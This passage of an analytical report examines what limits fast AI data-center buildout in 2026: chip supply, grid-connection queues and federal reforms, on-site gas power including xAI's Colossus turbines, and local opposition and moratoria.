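The memory makers also have cash, but they are wary of building too much. SK hynix is putting up the shells of new fabs early, then opening their clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) in stages and adding machines as demand appears. This protects the company if AI spending falls, but it also means that some of the shortage results from caution.

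The most prominent newcomer is Terafab, the chip factory project of Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. By October it was in talks with TSMC about working together. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on a call that several arrangements were possible but TSMC would have to run the factory. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain interpreted the whole call as an assertion of TSMC's bargaining power. A buyer with tens of billions of dollars may well get a fab, but it will probably need an existing chipmaker's consent and staff to produce useful chips there.

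### What $1 billion and $100 billion would buy

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were in operation. Many of the rest were presumably awaiting installation.

The stock of AI computing capacity is growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth at 3.3 times a year from 2022, while Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) puts it at 2.6 times for the most recent year. Sales growth has also slowed. Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023.

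Multiplying 20 million by 2.6 gives 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Quarterly sales give nearly the same total. The main chip companies shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, based on Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would add about 33 million during 2026, for a total of 53 million. A fair estimate for early December is about 50 million, but it could be well off because most of Epoch's estimates for individual chips have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction.

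To convert dollars into a share of this stock, suppose a chip with 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 costs $40,000, or $16,000 per H100-equivalent. At the same growth rate, sales in the last quarter of 2026 would be about 11.3 million.

| Spending on chips | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Share of one quarter's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 62,500 | about 0.1% | about 0.6% |
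| $100 billion | 6.25 million | about 12.5% | about 55% |

These sums cover only the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, servers, networks and buildings add a great deal to the cost. If they double the total, both shares of the stock fall by half.

A billion dollars buys about twelve hours of the world's output of AI chips. A buyer spending that much might wait months for an allocation but would hardly affect the market. A hundred billion dollars would take more than half of the industry's quarterly sales, and other customers have already reserved most of that supply. The buyer would have to outbid them, which would raise the price, or accept delivery over several years. The 12.5% is therefore an upper limit that no real buyer could reach soon.

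Waiting also shrinks the buyer's share of the world's stock. If all 6.25 million arrived a year late and the stock had meanwhile grown another 2.6 times, to 130 million, that share would be less than 5%. A buyer whose contract allowed a switch to newer chips would recover some of the loss, since each dollar would probably buy more computing power by then.

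## How long does a new data center wait for grid power?

A grid connection for a new data center often takes longer to get than the chips or the building. A large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to an article for investors, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). *Large Load Reform*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist), reports that developers in some American regions wait as long as seven years to bring a data center online.

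A developer usually can't shorten this wait by offering a higher price for electricity. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of running AI chips that many data centers would gladly pay double to get power this year, but utilities sell at regulated prices and have to treat similar customers alike. Often the lines that would carry the power don't exist yet.

### How a large load connects

A large load is a single big electricity user, such as a steelworks or a data center. Its developer applies for a connection to the local utility, which often also owns the nearby high-voltage lines. In most of the United States, a regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network and wholesale electricity market, also checks how the load would affect the wider system. The times below are rough.

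| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Application and deposit | the developer states the site, the megawatts and the start date, and pays toward the study | weeks |
| Engineering study | engineers model the grid with the new load and list the upgrades it needs | 3 months to 2 years |
| Upgrade agreement | the developer and the utility settle costs, guarantees and dates | a few months |
| Construction | the utility builds a substation and any new lines | 2 to 5 years, or more for long lines |
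| Energisation | the utility tests the equipment and the site raises its demand in stages | weeks to months |

Applying for grid power is cheap. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study, and another $200,000 if the site needs a detailed electrical simulation. These amounts come from *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states.

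The study has to show that the grid will still work if something breaks. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 megawatts, supply a district that uses 500. A new 300-megawatt data center would raise demand to 800, which the two lines can carry. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 800 and would overload. Connecting the data center would therefore require a third line or a stronger pair, even though the existing lines would have room to spare on almost every day of the year.

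Engineers also simulate how the data center responds in the first fraction of a second after a fault. Many sites switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and a sudden loss of demand can destabilise a grid much as a sudden loss of supply can. In July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid at once.

The upgrades can be expensive, though rarely by AI standards. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth around northern Virginia, most of it from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of spending on transmission, or $1.2 million per megawatt. A 100-megawatt site's share would be $120 million. At the earlier round figures of $3 per chip-hour and 1.5 megawatts per thousand chips, the site would earn about $1.75 billion a year in rent, so it could cover that share in 25 days, far less time than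 it takes to build the line.

### The other queue

Power plants also need permission to connect to the grid, but they wait in a separate queue, so their wait times don't measure how long data centers wait. News reports often confuse the two queues. At the end of 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted nearly 2,300 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage in American queues. The typical plant that had recently opened had taken about five years from its first request to connect.

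PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia. In August 2026 it accepted 715 proposed power projects, totaling 201.5 gigawatts, into the first cycle of its new study process, according to POWER Magazine. FERC had also approved a fast track for up to ten plants a year, each of at least 250 megawatts and able to open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*), but data centers can't use it to connect.

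The queues for data centers and power plants affect each other. A region that connects data centers faster than power plants will eventually run short of electricity, and PJM's last two auctions for future generating capacity each fell more than 6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. PJM's published queue includes both power plants and some requests for long-distance transmission service. Most data centers never join it because they normally apply to their utility, which adds the new demand to its existing service.

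### Waits by region

Waits are hard to compare because each utility has its own procedure and many published figures cover only the interconnection study. *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an account of the June orders by the law firm White & Case, puts existing studies at about nine months in some regions, with further delays as requests pile up. SPP offers a 90-day study to large loads paired with their own generation. PJM's studies take about two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

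| Place | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest American regions | up to 7 years | the whole wait |
| PJM | about 2 years | study only |
| Some other American regions | about 9 months | study only |
| SPP | 90 days | study only, for loads paired with generation |
| Malaysia | about 12 months | connection through a special fast lane |
| Dublin, Ireland | until about 2028 | expected pause on new data centers, announced in 2022 |

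Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, is one of the slow regions. Its main utility, Dominion, warned in 2024 that sites needing more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years for power.

In 2023, Malaysia's national utility created a fast-track process to attract data centers, which cut the time required from three to four years to about one. It had spare power plants and wanted the customers. In Ireland, by contrast, data centers already used about a fifth of the country's electricity, most of them were near Dublin, and the grid operator there did not expect to connect new ones for six years. A buyer willing to build anywhere can get power years sooner by choosing the right country, if the law allows the chips to be sent there.

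### Why the queues look so long

By mid-2026, requests to connect large loads in Texas had reached about 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. The requests totaled more than five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts.

Most of these projects will probably never be built. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt campus may apply at five sites and build at whichever connects first, which puts 2,500 megawatts into the queues for 500 of real demand. Some applicants have no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a place in line. Others ask for more power than they need, in case they want to expand. Such requests make sense for the applicant when each one costs a few hundred thousand dollars and a secured connection may be worth hundreds of millions.

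The supply of chips gives a rough check on the Texas total. At 1.5 megawatts per thousand chips, 427 gigawatts of data centers would hold about 285 million H100s, while the world's AI chips today amount to roughly 50 million H100-equivalents. That stock could reach 285 million within two or three years at recent growth rates, but the chips won't all go to Texas. Even so, if only a tenth of the requests are real, they would add demand equal to more than half of the state's current peak.

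False requests also slow down the real ones. Engineers have to decide which neighboring projects to include in a study. If they include a one-gigawatt campus that is later canceled, they may order a power line that nobody needs, and they have to repeat the study for everyone who was relying on that line.

PJM tries to filter the requests before using them in its forecasts. It counts near-term projects only if they have firm commitments, such as a construction agreement, and discounts later ones for uncertainty, according to a letter to its members (PJM, 2025). This change significantly lowered its forecast of large loads. The forecast affects how many power plants and lines the region pays for, so counting the same data center twice would raise costs for everyone. PJM also describes this concern in *Planning*, a chapter of its annual report. Even after filtering, the forecast is very high,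 with data centers adding about 30 gigawatts of demand between 2024 and 2030.

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is moving from relying on separate studies for each project to studying projects in batches, starting with one called Batch Zero. Under the old approach, if a line had room for 500 megawatts and three developers each wanted 400, each study could show enough room, although only one project would fit. A batch study models the projects together, divides the available capacity among them and identifies upgrades they can share. Rules ERCOT proposed in March 2026 would also require applicants to disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which should expose some of the duplicates.

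### The federal orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six grid operators to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones. The six serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand. ERCOT, the Texas operator, is not among them because its grid is largely separate from the rest of the country and mostly outside FERC's authority. FERC suggested that the rules cover new commercial or industrial sites that need at least 50 megawatts and connect at more than 69 kilovolts. Data centers that share a connection with a power plant come under separate provisions.

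The orders name five areas for reform:

- faster studies, taking no more than 60 to 90 days, that also consider ways to get more out of existing lines
- clearer upgrade costs, with protection for other customers if a data center never opens
- rules for large loads that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for users willing to limit their demand
- quicker studies of power plants built to serve a large load nearby

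Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with each of the five areas and found that only 6 of the 30 combinations were plausibly good enough. SPP's rules came closest. But FERC can't fix everything that holds data centers back. States still decide which power plants to allow and where, and what households and businesses pay for electricity, as FERC acknowledged in its summary of the orders.

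FERC gave the six grid operators 60 days to propose new rules, then extended the deadline to November. All six filed between 13 and 19 November. The most detailed account comes from Gayed, who uses the filings to recommend a maker of turbines and grid equipment. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, wants a non-refundable application fee of $250,000 and would make customers pay for upgrades even if they never build. SPP would spread no more than $25 million of a site's upgrade costs across the region. The proposals were still pending in early December. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so the first decisions are likely around mid-January 2027.

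On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the rules in an earlier PJM plan for cutting off large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said the rules intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

Under its new Fast Energization proposal, PJM would study power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. It would also require money and proof of readiness earlier, to weed out speculative projects. But the process would not start until late 2027, and the first batch would not finish until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). If construction then took two to three years, a data center in that batch would get its full connection in 2031 or 2032.

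John Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate electricity buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan's combined queue would slow both new power plants and customers' connections. This could well happen if a data center that its utility can now handle alone has to wait for hundreds of power plants in the same study. PJM replies that separate processes duplicate work and hide costs. In a statement quoted by Isabel Miller (2026) in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half*, it also concedes that new plants and lines are not arriving fast enough and that the study is the part it can speed up. Finishing the study a year sooner helps only if crews and equipment are ready to build what it calls for.

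### Connecting sooner by agreeing to use less

Grids are built for their busiest hours, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. In the example of the two lines, the utility could connect the 300-megawatt data center immediately if the customer agreed to shut it down whenever a line failed on a busy day. Under this arrangement, called non-firm service, the customer gives up guaranteed constant power but may avoid waiting years for upgrades.

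FERC approved a version of this for SPP on 5 June 2026. For up to seven years, a large load there can take power when the grid has room, while it arranges permanent supply. PJM's November proposal would let large loads connect on similar terms if they can cut their demand within five minutes of being told to. A customer that failed to comply once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it.

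Four other operators want to cut non-firm users automatically when the wholesale price reaches a set level: $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. A price of $25 is ordinary in SPP, so a data center there could lose power often, while the price in New England reaches $250 mainly when supplies are very tight.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could fit in this way. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that account for about 95% of peak US demand, and added a constant new load to each. Whenever the total rose above the region's previous seasonal peak, the new load had to cut its use by the difference. They calculated how big the new load could be before its cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it could use in a year.

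| Energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The cuts are usually partial. Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, or an average cut of about a quarter if spread over 85 hours. For the 100-megawatt site that earns $1.75 billion a year, the lost output would be worth about $4.4 million. That would be an excellent trade if flexible service let the site open even one year earlier, provided its software can save its work and slow down in time.

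The Duke estimate is an upper limit because it compares total demand with past peaks and leaves out the limits of individual lines. A region may have ten spare gigawatts while the substation next to the proposed site has none. Power plants also shut down for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low, so some of the apparently spare capacity is unavailable. The first data centers to connect would also use up some of the 76 gigawatts, leaving later ones with more frequent cuts to their power.

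PJM's independent market monitor doubts that data centers would cut their demand when asked. It argues that PJM lacks the technical means to control individual sites as it controls power plants, and wants data centers to bring their own generation, according to Energy Central. A company running a valuable training job has a strong reason to ignore a request to cut demand, so PJM's proposed penalties, and equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect a site remotely, are more convincing than a promise to comply.

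### Transformers, switchgear and late openings

A data center with an approved connection still has to wait for equipment. Large transformers reduce the hundreds of thousands of volts on long-distance lines to a level the site can use. Switchgear, which includes switches and circuit breakers, isolates a fault before it can do more damage. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, put the average lead time for large power transformers at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. Medium-voltage switchgear often takes about a year, and high-voltage breakers can take much longer.

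Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, by hand, from a special grade of steel, and they have been slow to add factories after earlier slumps. A rich buyer can still gain time by reserving production slots before it has a site, or by buying a used transformer if one happens to match its needs. Utilities and big developers already do both, so a newcomer waits behind them.

Utilities can sometimes avoid building new lines. Sensors can show when cool or windy weather lets a line safely carry more power, and crews can hang higher-capacity cables on existing towers. An industry group told FERC that such upgrades often take one to three years. Its members sell the equipment, but the estimate is believable because these projects need little new land.

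Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 would open late. The estimate includes delays with causes other than power, and it counts a three-month delay the same as a two-year one. Delays are costly when the chips have already arrived. If $2 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, each month in a warehouse costs their owner about $33 million.

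The fastest way to get a grid connection may be to buy one that already exists. Bitcoin miners secured large amounts of power years ago, and many now lease their sites to AI companies. In July 2025 the AI cloud company CoreWeave agreed to buy the bitcoin miner Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, largely to gain control of more than a gigawatt of power. Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October, after a large investor argued that the price was too low.

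## Can a buyer generate its own power instead?

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can build a power plant next to its data center. On-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power, lets the data center run before the utility finishes its lines. Some sites connect to the grid later and keep the plant as a backup. The developer still has to wait for generating equipment, a gas supply and usually an air permit, but for some kinds of equipment the wait is much shorter than for a grid connection.

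### Five ways round the grid queue

The figures below are rough estimates for late 2026. Lead times run from order to first power, and costs per kilowatt cover a finished plant but not fuel.

| Option | Lead time | Cost | Scale | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 5 years or more for a new order | $2,500–3,000 per kilowatt | 200 to over 1,000 megawatts per plant | factory slots |
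| Small turbines and engines | 1–3 years new, a few months rented | $1,500–2,500 per kilowatt | 2–60 megawatts each | air permits |
| Fuel cells | 6–18 months | $3,000–4,500 per kilowatt | under 1 megawatt each, combined in hundreds | price and few makers |
| Solar with batteries | 1.5–3 years | about $7,000 per kilowatt of steady supply | as much as the land allows | land and cloudy weeks |
| Site beside an existing power plant | 1–3 years | $80–110 per megawatt-hour | up to about 2,000 megawatts | few suitable plants, changing rules |

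Large gas plants use the least fuel per unit of electricity because they use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about $26 per megawatt-hour in a large plant and $38 in a small turbine. An AI company can easily afford the difference, so many developers have turned to smaller machines. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* reports that they are buying truck-mounted generators and turbines designed for aircraft or cruise ships.

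Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit little of the pollution that causes smog, which makes permits easier to get.

Solar power needs no fuel, but it takes a lot of land. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a steady 100-megawatt load needs at least 400 megawatts of panels, covering about 10 square kilometres. Running the load through 14 hours of darkness takes 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries. At $1,000 per kilowatt of panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour of batteries, the system costs $680 million, or about $7,000 per kilowatt of steady supply. A run of cloudy days would still require more panels or a gas backup.

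A buyer that builds next to an existing power plant avoids the wait for a new one, but takes electricity that other customers were using. In November 2024, FERC rejected a plan to send more power directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant to an Amazon data center next door, and the companies later changed the deal so that the power would go through the grid. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that FERC is still revising its policy on such sites.

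A site without a grid connection also has to buy spare machines. Five 20-megawatt turbines can supply 100 megawatts, but the developer needs seven to keep going when one fails while another is down for maintenance. That adds 40% to the equipment bill. During AI training, thousands of chips also pause and restart together, so their demand for power swings faster than a turbine can follow. Analysts quoted by S&P Global say smoothing these swings is one of the main uses of batteries at data centers.

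### The queue for turbines

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In its second-quarter results, GE Vernova (2026) reported that its orders and reservations had grown from 100 to 116 gigawatts in three months. A reservation is a deposit that holds a future place on the production line, and GE Vernova is now selling places for 2032. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's orders and reservations had reached 122 gigawatts by the end of the third quarter. In that quarter, the company shipped 5 gigawatts and signed contracts for 11. Jaffe (2026) puts the August backlog at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines.

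GE Vernova is increasing its output, mainly by adding machines and workers at existing plants. It planned to reach 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, and aims for 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (Quartz, 2026). If it meets those targets and output grows steadily between them, it will fill its present contracts around mid-2031. Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it would try to double its output within two years. All three companies remember the early 2000s, when American orders collapsed soon after a boom and left them with idle factories.

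The turbine shortage has raised prices. GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. Data centers are only part of the reason, since about 80% of its roughly 100 gas customers are utilities and other traditional buyers. A developer in a hurry can offer to buy one of those customers' places in the queue, but this doesn't increase the supply of turbines.

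### What two years are worth

At $3 per chip-hour, the data center in the earlier examples earns about $17.5 million a year in rent per megawatt. If chips, buildings, electricity, staff and interest cost 80% of that, the profit is $3.5 million per megawatt each year, so getting power two years sooner is worth $7 million per megawatt.

Some of this would go on more expensive electricity. If on-site power costs $40 per megawatt-hour more than grid power, it adds about $350,000 per megawatt a year, or $0.7 million over the two years. That leaves $6.3 million per megawatt, or $6,300 per kilowatt, to spend on equipment that a grid customer wouldn't need. The developer could buy a gas plant for $2,500 per kilowatt, run it for two years, scrap it when the grid connection arrived and still be $3,800 per kilowatt better off. A 50% rise in turbine prices would hardly change this decision.

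Speed is worth far more to a developer whose chips have already arrived. The developer bears the cost of the chips whether or not they run, so two idle years would lose it nearly all of the rent, more than $30 million per megawatt.

For a developer that has not yet bought chips, the answer depends heavily on chip rental prices. With the same costs, the site breaks even at $2.40 per chip-hour. At $1.70, the price of one-year H100 contracts in October 2025, it would lose money, and getting power earlier would only make the losses start sooner.

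### How xAI powered Colossus

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, became the leading example of fast data center construction with Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI used an empty factory where Electrolux had made kitchen appliances, and local officials announced the project on 5 June 2024. xAI reports that it built the first stage, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months.

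The 122 days don't include the time needed to construct the building, make the chips or get full grid power. At 1.5 megawatts per thousand chips, the first stage needed about 150 megawatts, but the factory's existing connection could supply only about 8. xAI made up most of the difference with gas turbines on trailers and used Tesla batteries to smooth the load. A new substation brought 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025, nearly a year after the announcement.

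The turbines had no air permits, which the federal Clean Air Act requires before anyone builds or runs a large source of pollution. xAI applied for its first permits about six months after it began running as many as 35 turbines, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, from the Southern Environmental Law Center, gives the most detailed chronology. The center's lawyers represent opponents of the turbines. Aerial photographs the lawyers obtained in April 2025 showed 35 turbines, though xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images later that month showed more than 30 giving off heat.

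In June 2025 the lawyers gave notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, would sue. xAI then removed the turbines it did not plan to seek permits for, and on 2 July the county health department approved the other 15. Opponents appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. xAI ran its turbines in Memphis for about a year before it had a permit, and no regulator or court stopped it.

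xAI used the same approach on a larger scale for its second data center, Colossus 2. In July 2025, an affiliate bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. That month, the state's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would not need permits, because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. By the end of the year, the company had installed 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, according to the NAACP's complaint.

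This time the legal trouble lasted. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable and temporary turbines require permits. Wittenberg's *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (2026) reports that xAI applied for a permit for 41 turbines that month and got it on 10 March, a week after one of its officials discussed the project at the White House. The NAACP sued anyway in April over the turbines already running, and in May it asked the court to shut them down. It says xAI had added six more by then (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas*, 2026). Opponents have also appealed the March permit.

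The federal government sided with xAI in June. An official argued that hindering the company would weaken the American military, which uses a version of its chatbot Grok (Route Fifty (2026), in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*). On 19 October the court refused the Justice Department's request to end the case, and on 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss it. She ruled that the turbines do not count as mobile sources and that the state regulator's contrary opinion does not bind the court (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). As of early December, the court had not publicly ruled on the request for a shutdown.

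Fines alone would probably not have deterred xAI. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A year of fines could reach $45 million if the court counted the whole plant as one violation, or $1.2 billion if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately. At the $3.5 million per megawatt assumed above, 495 megawatts of running chips would earn about $1.7 billion in profit in a year. A shutdown order is the greater threat because xAI could not pay to keep operating.

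In Memphis and Southaven, the buyer spent money to avoid several delays. It bought an existing building and a former power plant site, rented turbines that were available within months, and paid crews to install everything quickly. It still needed a grid connection and air permits, but it could start without them. This worked well in Memphis, where both arrived when the chips were already earning revenue. In Southaven, it left hundreds of megawatts dependent on a judge's decision.

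Other developers may find this hard to copy. Regulators accepted xAI's view of the law, or at least did not enforce a different one, and the company had a supply of mobile turbines that few competitors had yet thought to rent. Judge Brown's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but the ruling and the federal agency's statement make the trailer argument a much riskier basis for a new site.

### Plans, orders and running plants

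Most on-site gas power for data centers is planned rather than running. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 2 gigawatts running at data centers worldwide in March 2026 and about 57 times as much planned, 114 gigawatts across 115 projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90% of the projects are in the United States.

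In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs the data firm Cleanview, identifies 59 American data centers with plans to generate about 90 gigawatts of their own power, more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country. An earlier edition of his research found 46 sites and 56 gigawatts, and developers had announced 90% of those projects in 2025. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, Thomas was at first skeptical of many of the projects, because the duplicates that inflate the grid queues also appear among them.

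Equipment orders are better evidence than announcements because a buyer loses money by backing out. SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts placed in the second quarter of 2026. Only about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centers, so much of the 75 gigawatts is probably other makers' turbines, engines and fuel cells. Goldman Sachs expected in November 2025 that on-site plants would meet a quarter to a third of growth in data centers' electricity demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026).

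The orders make that forecast look plausible, and perhaps low. But a turbine on order may be years from delivery, and it will then need a gas pipeline with spare capacity and a permit to run.

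## Can local opposition stop a data center that money could build?

A developer with chips, generators and a gas supply still needs local permission to build. In the United States, cities, towns and counties make most decisions about land use, and a few elected officials can refuse a project worth billions of dollars. Such refusals have become increasingly common since 2024. Some have ended a project, while others have moved it a few miles or delayed it by a year.

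### What a town has to approve

Zoning rules set out what owners may build on each piece of land. If the rules already allow data centers on a site, officials generally have to approve any plan that meets the written standards. Many large sites are zoned as farmland, though, so the developer must ask the council to change the rules, and the council is usually free to refuse.

| Approval | What it settles | Who decides | Time |
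|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or annexation | whether a data center may stand on the land, and under whose rules | city council or county board | 3–12 months |
| Site plan | height, noise, traffic and distance from homes | planning staff or commission | 2–6 months |
| Water and sewer agreement | how much water the site may take and discharge | city or water district | a few months |
| Tax agreement | how much property tax the company pays, and for how long | city council or county board | 1–3 months |

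Rezoning land for a data center normally requires a public hearing, and a large, angry crowd can persuade the council to vote no or the developer to withdraw. Opponents who lose the vote can sue, often over procedure. In December 2023, Prince William County in Virginia rezoned about 2,100 acres for one of the largest data center projects in the world. A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not properly advertised the hearing.

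Many places also let residents collect signatures to force a public vote. A referendum lets voters decide on a measure the council has already passed, and an initiative lets residents propose a rule. In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents drafted an initiative about a former General Motors plant where a developer proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data center campus. The initiative would require voters' approval for any project there costing more than $450 million, and a developer who lost the vote would need another referendum for each new plan (Ballotpedia, 2026).

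A moratorium stops a local government from accepting or approving applications for a fixed period, usually while it writes new rules. It affects every developer, including those who have not yet chosen a site.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March, according to Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026).

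The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The first quarter of 2026 was therefore about five-sixths of that, although some headlines reported that it exceeded the 2025 total.

The $130 billion combines projects that will never open with others that may open a few months late. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. If the same proportions held in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked. Outsiders can't easily check the list because Data Center Watch sells its project-level data. The firm also advises clients on political risk, so it gains from concern about local opposition.

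Deciding whether opposition caused a delay also takes judgment. Rogelberg describes a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, whose developer, Natelli Investments, withdrew after protests and petitions. Natelli blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents may have prompted those changes, but a developer short of power or tenants could also use them as an excuse to withdraw.

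The pace slowed in the second quarter, when Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion. These were more than half of the large projects it had begun tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of groups barely grew, to 843. For the third quarter, the research firm Relae counted only cancellations and found 16, worth $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The two firms' definitions differ too much to compare the two quarters, but Relae's figures leave little doubt that opponents now stop some very large projects.

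### Moratoria in New York, Maine and Seattle

New York's legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). On 14 July 2026 she signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected projects at $10 billion. According to the governor's announcement (*First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, WebWire), the state plans to use the year to write rules that protect other electricity customers and set up a framework for payments to host communities. When the pause ends, developers may therefore face new charges rather than a ban.

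Maine's bill would have paused projects over 20 megawatts while officials studied their effects (Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026)). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and according to Data Center Watch, the state came one House vote short of a ban. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* that emails later showed a developer planning a data center in the town of Jay had collected local letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto. A few letters cost almost nothing, and the developer needed to influence only one official.

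Seattle's city council approved a one-year moratorium on large data centers on 9 June, according to Seattle DJC's *Seattle puts 1-year pause on new large data centers* (2026). Days earlier, a developer was still planning a data center downtown (KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026)). Filing before a moratorium can make sense because Washington generally applies the rules in force on the day a developer files a complete building application. By July, several other cities in the state had passed their own moratoria (Josie's *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026)).

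Some places now act before anyone has proposed a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031 because of limited water. Even in Texas, long among the easiest states to build in, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit in the summer.

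A moratorium may delay a data center by less time than the moratorium lasts. If a site must wait four years for grid power and the utility keeps working on the connection, a one-year pause on permits need not delay the opening. The same pause could delay the opening by a full year at a site that plans to run on rented turbines.

### What voters decided in November and December

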